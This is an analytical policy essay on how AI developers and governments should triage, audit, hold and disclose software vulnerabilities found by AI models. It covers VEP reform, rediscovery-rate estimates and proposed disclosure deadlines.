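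A dishonest holder could hide a retained flaw in the queue and blame a shortage of staff for the delay. To make that harder, the developer should record who moved a finding down the queue and why. An auditor can check the oldest entries first.

The board can also make rules for whole classes of flaw, so that nobody has to weigh secrecy for each report. Curl, for example, puts low- and medium-severity reports on a public tracker. In a May message quoted in *Documentation* (Peisach, 2026), Linus Torvalds proposed a broader rule, that any "security" bug found by AI should be public. The Linux kernel documentation now includes that rule and reserves the private list for urgent, easily exploited bugs that threaten many users of correctly configured systems. According to Tom's Hardware, reports must also include a verified reproducer, so the person who found the bug has to do much of the checking.

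A badly drawn rule is wrong for every flaw it covers. The technical type of a bug, for instance, is a poor basis for one. Anthropic's public list of CVEs includes many cases in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, and their severity ranges from low to critical. The developer should base its rules on facts that a reviewer can check and that affect whether disclosure is safe. It might start with these:

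- **The maintainer is active:** report the flaw and publish it on the normal schedule.
- **The flaw is already public:** add any useful details to the public report, except for a working exploit.
- **Attackers are already using the flaw:** follow the faster schedule for such cases.
- **Nobody can patch the flaw, or a fix would take years:** send the case to the board.

The Norvane router falls under the rule for active maintainers as long as Norvane is in business. If the company closed, the case would go to the board. The board could later turn its decision into a rule for other abandoned routers.

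Delegating approval by severity reduces the work further. An analyst could approve low- and medium-severity reports, a senior colleague high-severity ones, and the head of disclosure critical ones. The most experienced people would then review the reports where a mistake would do the most harm, but severity doesn't measure the risk of disclosure itself. For example, a medium-severity flaw in a medical implant that nobody can update might be a harder case than a critical flaw in a browser that updates itself overnight.

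The developer can deal with this by letting staff at every level approve disclosure on schedule or send a case to the board, but never approve a delay themselves. If Claude rated a serious flaw too low, a junior analyst might approve the report, but the maintainer would still receive it, so no one could use a low rating to keep the flaw secret.

### Auditing a random sample

When staff make thousands of decisions without the board, someone has to find out how often those decisions are wrong. An auditor could choose 300 of the 6,009 confirmed findings at random and review each decision from the original evidence. At 20 minutes a finding, the audit would take 100 hours, nearly as long as the board's meetings in a year, so the auditor would need separate staff.

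If 1% of the decisions were wrong, the auditor would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding no errors in a sample of 300. If the auditor found none, they could therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate was below about 1%, which still allows about 60 wrong decisions among the 6,009. If the auditor found one error, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or more than 90 decisions.

To bring the limit down from 60 wrong decisions to about six, the auditor would have to check roughly 2,400 findings, or 40% of the total. Choosing the sample more carefully would be a better use of the auditor's time, because some errors matter much more than others. Overrating 60 trivial bugs would mostly waste effort, but wrongly delaying one report on Norvane's router could leave millions of people exposed.

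The auditor should therefore check every delay the board granted and every finding the outside firms rejected. Rechecking the 367 findings rejected so far would take about 120 hours. Wrongly rejecting a finding could be serious, because the maintainer might never learn of the flaw. The auditor could check a random sample of the rest.

A separate sample of the waiting candidates would help fill the gap in the evidence about Claude's low ratings. Suppose 20,000 of them carry a low or medium rating. If human reviewers examined 300 of these at random and found nothing serious, there could still be about 200 serious flaws among the 20,000. But the developer would know much more than it does now, and it could repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the rating instructions.

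As with candidates missing from the ledger, a random sample would probably miss a few findings that someone had deliberately held back. To catch them, the auditor would need to compare every finding's date with the records of what the developer reported.

### Whether the VEP has to change

Governments face the same problem of volume, and it is harder for them because some of their agencies want to use the vulnerabilities they find. In September, Jason Healey and Daniel argued that the United States must change how it decides which vulnerabilities to retain for offensive operations, because AI will find so many more of them. They want to move beyond the VEP, as their title puts it. They assume that most governments conduct offensive operations, whether to protect themselves, steal secrets or disrupt adversaries.

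In an interview with AFP a month later, Daniel predicted "a flood of vulnerabilities, a flood of patches and a flood of mitigations." He said much of what AI tools report is either not real or affects software that is never exposed to the internet, so triage has to improve. He is describing a problem with checking and ranking findings, which a new equities board would not correct.

The main reason to doubt that the process needs a large overhaul is that few flaws seem to require a decision about whether to keep them secret. Healey himself once made this point in a talk described by Fortune (2016), where he asked the audience how many vulnerabilities the NSA was keeping. Most guessed hundreds and some guessed thousands. His research, based on interviews, public documents and budgets, suggested only dozens, which he said had shocked him.

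Officials and outside commentators also treated retention as unusual. In 2014 the NSA's director, Admiral Mike Rogers, testified that the default was to disclose, according to OODA Loop. Just Security reports that the president's review group wanted the government to keep zero-days secret only in "rare instances". When the charter appeared in 2017, the ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, described it as a way to identify the "small minority of cases" in which spying or policing should take priority over disclosure.

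These sources show what people wanted, or how things stood a decade ago, better than they show what agencies do now. ODNI's count of 39 disclosures in fiscal year 2023 doesn't fully show current practice either, because it leaves out the flaws that agencies kept. Zero Day expected the number kept to grow under the Trump administration, which had promised more government hacking. An agency with a capable AI model could also find far more flaws worth keeping than it could in 2016.

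Even if retention remains rare, the VEP could break down under the work of identifying which flaws to retain. Suppose the NSA found 6,009 eligible flaws in a year, as many as Anthropic's reviewers have confirmed. The secretariat would have to circulate about 24 every working day, and any agency with a stake would have five business days to respond to each. If agencies disagreed about only 1%, the board would have five new cases at each monthly meeting, which it could probably manage, but the agencies' reviewers would be overwhelmed much sooner.

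An overloaded process would favour whichever agency had found the flaw. If the NSA recommended keeping the Norvane flaw secret and the Department of Homeland Security had no time to read the notice, the recommendation might take effect without any objection or real discussion. The presumption of disclosure would offer little protection, because it depends on someone asking the NSA to justify its recommendation.

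Healey and Daniel are therefore probably right that the VEP has to change, but a larger board would not solve this problem. It would be better to send fewer flaws through the process. An agency that does not want to retain a flaw could send it straight to the vendor, as CISA already does with the reports it collects. The secretariat would circulate only proposals to retain a flaw or delay disclosure, and each would need written agreement from a defensive agency that had read it.

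The yearly review of retained flaws would also limit how many the government could responsibly keep. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 50 flaws would take about 17 hours a year. Reviewing 500 would take nearly 170 hours, or about 14 hours at every monthly meeting before the board heard any new cases. If the board could not review each retained flaw properly, the agencies would have to disclose some of them or find more reviewers.

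## Setting how long a finding may be held

The longer a finding is held, the more time other people have to discover the same flaw and thieves have to copy the record. A yearly review does little good if a criminal finds the flaw in the second month. Longer holding also increases the number of findings a thief could take at once. At 26 confirmed findings a day, holding each one for 90 days keeps about 2,340 in the store.

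If a single holder has a 2% chance of a breach each year, as assumed earlier, a finding held for 90 days has about a 0.5% chance of being stolen. The chance that someone else discovers the flaw in that time is probably higher, and researchers have tried to measure it.

### Two studies from 2017

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. They thought the collection resembled what a government might hold. Outsiders publicly disclosed a median of 5.7% of the flaws per one-year interval and 0.87% per 90-day interval. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone disclosed its flaw.

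Those results do not agree well. If the risk is the same every year, an average life of 6.9 years implies that outsiders disclose about 13.5% of the flaws a year, more than twice the median yearly share. One reason may be that the life expectancy is based on only 127 exploits and excludes those in software that no longer gets updates. The yearly shares also varied a great deal, so their median is only a rough guide.

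A second group studied bug reports that software makers had received. In July 2017 they put rediscovery at 15% to 20% a year (The Hill, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). Herr and Schneier (2017) then admitted a mistake in the data for Google's Chrome browser in *What You See Is What You Get*. Some of the duplicate reports came from Google's own automated testing software, and others from one person reporting the same bug twice.

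*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), in figures corrected that October, covers 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity. Of these, 12.7% were reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was only 3.5% for OpenSSL, but that project's records are incomplete. For example, two groups found Heartbleed within days of each other, and OpenSSL credited only one.

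The two studies differ mainly because they counted different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often flaws in a private collection became public, and skilled people had chosen those flaws for their usefulness in attacks. Herr and colleagues counted cases where two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker, in popular programs that many people examine for flaws to earn rewards. An AI developer's backlog of ordinary flaws in open-source software is closer to what Herr and colleagues studied. Others may find the minor flaws in that backlog even more easily. The reward platform Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicates for 16.9% of its most severe bugs and for more than 25% in each of the next two categories.

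Neither study could count people who found a flaw and kept quiet. Clary (2017) pointed out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of government secrecy worry most about this group, and that RAND's figures also exclude theft. The Shadow Brokers' leak provides a small sample from a real government store. Of five serious flaws in the leak, someone else had already found one and the software's maker had patched it, but five flaws are too few for a reliable rediscovery rate.

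### A formula for the chance of rediscovery

Suppose others find a share *r* of flaws each year, and the risk is the same every day. The chance that someone finds a particular flaw within *t* days is then:

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(t/365)

At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else discovers a flaw while it is held for 90 days is 1 − 0.943^(90/365), or 1.4%. If others instead find half of all flaws within *h* days, the chance over *t* days is P = 1 − 0.5^(t/h).

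The table applies these formulas to Anthropic's 4,147 confirmed but unreported findings. That number includes duplicates, so the counts in brackets are upper estimates. The last row uses a deliberately pessimistic assumption.

| Data or assumption | Share others find in a year | Share in 90 days, by the formula | Share in 90 days, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's exploits | 5.7% | 1.4% (60) | 0.9% (36) |
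| Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% (115) | 9.5% (394) |
| Herr and colleagues' full data | 12.7% | 3.3% (137) | No figure |
| Android | 21.9% | 5.9% (245) | 20.2% (838) |
| Half of all flaws within six weeks | 99.8% | 77% (3,208) | No figure |

The original estimate of 15% to 20% a year works out to about 4% to 5% over 90 days. But the measured share for both Chrome and Android is more than three times what the formula gives, because most duplicates arrived in the first month.

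Part of that early peak comes from the way the researchers collected the data. Once a maker releases a patch, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so later discoveries go uncounted. But flaws also differ in difficulty, so many people may find an easy one within weeks while a hard one goes undiscovered for years.

Suppose a fifth of the 4,147 findings are easy enough that others rediscover half of them within six weeks, and the rest are as hard to find as RAND's. Others would then find about 17% of the total in 90 days and 25% in a year, so two thirds of the year's rediscoveries would come in the first 90 days. A custodian that waits three months before acting would be too late for most of the easy flaws, though others would have found few of the hard ones.

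The custodian can check whether a flaw is easy to find by running a widely available model on the same code. If that model also finds the flaw, the custodian should assume others will find it soon. If only an unreleased model can find it, the custodian probably has more time, though perhaps only until another developer releases a similar model.

### Rediscovery in 2026

In April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes his argument that AI tools lead many people to the same bugs. He also asked how many others had found the flaw and not reported it. The case shows how quickly a flaw can be rediscovered, but a flaw with eleven reports is unusual, so the case doesn't show that others find half of all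 flaws within six weeks.

In late April, Hyunwoo Kim told Linux's security team about a way to take full control of Linux machines, which became known as Dirty Frag. In May, Kim agreed with the makers of Linux distributions, the packaged versions that people install, to keep it secret for five days while they prepared patches. Outsiders published details within hours, before any distribution had a patch ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. According to The Decoder, the outsiders had independently found the same class of flaw. But Kim had already submitted patches in public, which may have helped them.

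Maintainers have noticed the same pattern. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Bachmeyer, 2026) cites Clemens Lang of Red Hat's cryptography team, who said that separate groups using AI were reporting the same issues. Some of these duplicates arrived while the first report was still secret.

None of these cases gives a rate, though the 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them come closer to giving one. In September, when Garrity counted the 18, Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 findings as fixed. If the 18 were among the 202, they made up about 9%. If the 202 findings had waited 60 days on average, 9% would be equivalent to about 43% a year, but Garrity did not give the waiting times.

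The 9% could be too high, because a finding that already has a patch is likely to become public sooner than one without. A programmer may also have removed some of the flaws by accident while rewriting the code. But the figure could also be too low, because it leaves out anyone who found a flaw and told nobody. At least one case was a real rediscovery. VulnCheck noted that the security company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

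Anthropic could probably calculate a much better rate. Its reviewers check whether a fix already exists before they write a report, so the company should know how many confirmed findings it dropped because they had already been fixed. It could publish that number with the discovery and patch dates, grouped by month to avoid identifying any project. Until Anthropic or another developer publishes such figures, a custodian should plan for a rate well above RAND's, without assuming that every flaw is like Anand's.

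### The clocks now in use

Deadlines for publishing flaws became common because private reports alone had not worked. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, recalled that Google had reported flaws without set deadlines for more than a decade, and that many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team's 90-day limit gave software makers a reason to fix flaws sooner.

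| Holder | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, for reports before 2027 | The report to the maintainer | 90 days | An agreed extension |
| Anthropic, for reports from 1 January 2027 | The report to the maintainer | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, 7 if attackers are using the flaw | 14 more days for a maintainer who is making progress, or 7 if attackers are using the flaw; special circumstances |
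| OpenAI | Nothing | No fixed limit | Not applicable |
| VEP | The decision to retain | A year until the next review | Another decision to retain |

OpenAI's policy lists reasons for publishing a finding but sets no number of days for any of them, so a finding could stay private for years without violating the policy.

The VEP's yearly review made some sense at RAND's rediscovery rate, because others would find only about 6% of the retained flaws between reviews. Clary thought in 2017 that if intelligence agencies' flaws lasted as long as those RAND studied, prompt disclosure would bring relatively little benefit. But at the overall rate that Herr and colleagues measured, the board would have to review each flaw about every five months to keep the risk at 6%. If others found half of all flaws within six weeks, it would have to review each one every three or four days. An agency with many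 easily found flaws could not keep up, and would do better to disclose them.

Anthropic's deadlines, which look much stricter, limit only the time after it reports a flaw. Suppose its model had found the Norvane flaw on 1 March 2026, an outside firm had confirmed it in April, and Anthropic had told Norvane on 4 January 2027. If Anthropic published the details on 3 February, it would meet its 30-day target despite having known about the flaw for eleven months.

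Anthropic promises to notify maintainers of a vulnerability as soon as possible but sets no deadline for doing so. In May, it described the industry convention as 90 days from discovery and said its own policy took this approach. A limit that ran from discovery would cover the 4,147 findings, but the current one, which starts when maintainers are notified, does not.

Shorter deadlines after a report could lengthen the wait before the report is sent. If a maintainer can fix only two flaws in 30 days, a considerate developer will send two and keep the rest. The developer's published record would then suggest that it acts promptly, even as its backlog of unreported findings grew. The ledger gives a finding's discovery date once Anthropic has reported it, so outsiders can measure the delay for reported findings but not for those still waiting.

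Anthropic also generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree about severity. Since maintainers often rate flaws lower than Claude does, some findings that Claude rated high will get 45 days instead of 30. The extension is modest, and probably fair if the maintainer is right.

### Reporting faster or slowing down

Maintainers have good reasons for asking Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. If a volunteer received ten reports at once and fixed them one at a time at that pace, eight would still be open after a 30-day deadline. The true average is probably longer, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported by then, and the hardest ones were probably among those still open.

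Anthropic holding back a finding doesn't make it harder for anyone else to discover. A maintainer can fix the worst flaw first, notice that two flaws have the same cause, or turn off a risky feature, but only for the flaws they know about. Early reporting does put more copies of the details in volunteers' mailboxes, where thieves might find them.

A reasonable compromise is to send the maintainer a short list of each finding's severity and the part of the program it affects, and let the maintainer choose when to ask for the full reports. Anthropic already tries to agree on a pace before sending many findings to one project, and it exempts flaws that attackers are using. It should also exempt critical flaws that a widely available model can find, because waiting is most dangerous for those.

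Some people want to publish AI-found flaws at once. One maintainer was tempted to stop keeping them secret, assuming that anyone else with an AI tool could easily find them. Bachmeyer agreed that such flaws should count as already public. In the same mailing-list discussion, the company ROI AI replied that publishing the reports was "careless", but accepted that maintainers could work on a fix in public if they left out the sensitive details.

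The evidence on attacks mostly supports ROI AI, at least for serious flaws. In late April a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a Linux flaw it had found with a one-hour AI scan, and Iranian attackers were using it within days. With an AI model's help, Anand turned patches for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers think most of the recent growth in exploitation comes from flaws that are already public. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that, for half of the flaws attackers use, the first confirmed attack now comes within 80 days of disclosure, down from 120 a year earlier.

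Most published flaws never reach that point. VulnCheck traced 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI in the first half of 2026 and knew of attacks on only 14, or 1.3%. Publishing a minor flaw early therefore usually does little harm, and it saves maintainers the trouble of keeping it secret. For a serious flaw, the developer should tell the maintainer quickly but give users a chance to get a patch before publishing the details. Anthropic generally waits 30 days after a patch before releasing full technical details. The delay still helps against attackers who lack the skill to study the patch, but Anand's experiment suggests it will not hold back capable ones for long.

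### When an unreported finding should expire

A developer needs a rule for findings it never gets round to reporting. It can send them to the maintainer without review, hand them to a coordinator or delete them.

Sending unreviewed reports gets the information to the people who can use it, but leaves them to do the checking. Anthropic had sent 1,129 such reports by May, of which Mythos Preview had rated 175 high or critical. If Anthropic sent all 28,365 waiting candidates to the 680 projects it has already contacted, each project would receive about 42. At 20 minutes per report, each project would spend 14 hours checking them, and many would turn out not to be vulnerabilities. The developer should send unreviewed reports only to maintainers who have agreed to take them, and should include a test that reproduces the problem. Confirmed findings don't leave this work to maintainers, since a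 reviewer has already checked them.

A coordinator can help when the maintainer does not respond or several vendors share the flaw. OpenAI's policy allows the company to report to coordinators and government bodies instead of the vendor in some circumstances. Industry groups are also adding capacity. The Linux Foundation launched its Akrites project in mid-2026 to handle disclosure at the scale AI requires, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026).

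A handover can look like progress when the finding has only moved to another queue. The developer should therefore remain responsible until the coordinator agrees to take the case, and the original deadline should keep running.

Deleting a finding prevents its theft but leaves the flaw in the software. If a developer deleted its report on Norvane's router, the router's owners would be just as exposed, and nobody would be working on a fix. A developer could also delete findings to make its stockpile look smaller. It should never delete a finding that a reviewer has confirmed while the flaw remains unfixed. It can reduce minor, unchecked candidates to short entries, though some may be more serious than they look.

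The limits below combine these options. They are starting points, and a developer should shorten them if it measures a high rate of rediscovery.

| Finding | Longest wait before a report | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are already using it | One day after the developer learns of the attacks | The developer sends whatever evidence it has |
| Confirmed, critical or high severity | 7 days after confirmation | The maintainer gets the reviewer's notes, even if the report is unfinished; a coordinator steps in if there is no reply |
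| Confirmed, medium or low severity | 30 days after confirmation | The maintainer gets a short list and can ask for the details |
| Unreviewed, rated critical or high | 30 days after discovery | A willing maintainer gets it unreviewed; otherwise a coordinator is asked to take it |
| Unreviewed, rated medium or low | 90 days after discovery | The developer deletes the details and keeps a short entry |

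Before sending a report, the developer should check whether the latest version of the software still has the flaw. That would have caught the 18 findings that somebody had already patched, and spared their maintainers unnecessary reports.

Anthropic could not meet these limits at its recent pace, because its reviewers confirm findings almost three times as fast as it reports them. If it reported every new finding within seven days of confirming it, fewer than 200 would be waiting at any time.

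The existing queue would need a separate plan. Clearing 4,147 findings in 90 days would mean about 46 extra reports a day. If these were spread evenly over 680 projects, each project would receive one every two weeks, which is about the time it takes to patch a serious bug. But a few heavily used projects would receive far more, and the developer might have to pay for help with the fixes or ask its board for a longer schedule.

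A developer that keeps missing the limits should stop scanning projects whose findings are overdue until it has caught up. During the pause, attackers may find flaws that the developer would have found first, so the pause should not extend to projects that can still handle reports. Curl's maintainers, for example, dealt with most of their 45 reports quickly, so Anthropic would have no reason to stop scanning curl because another project had fallen behind.
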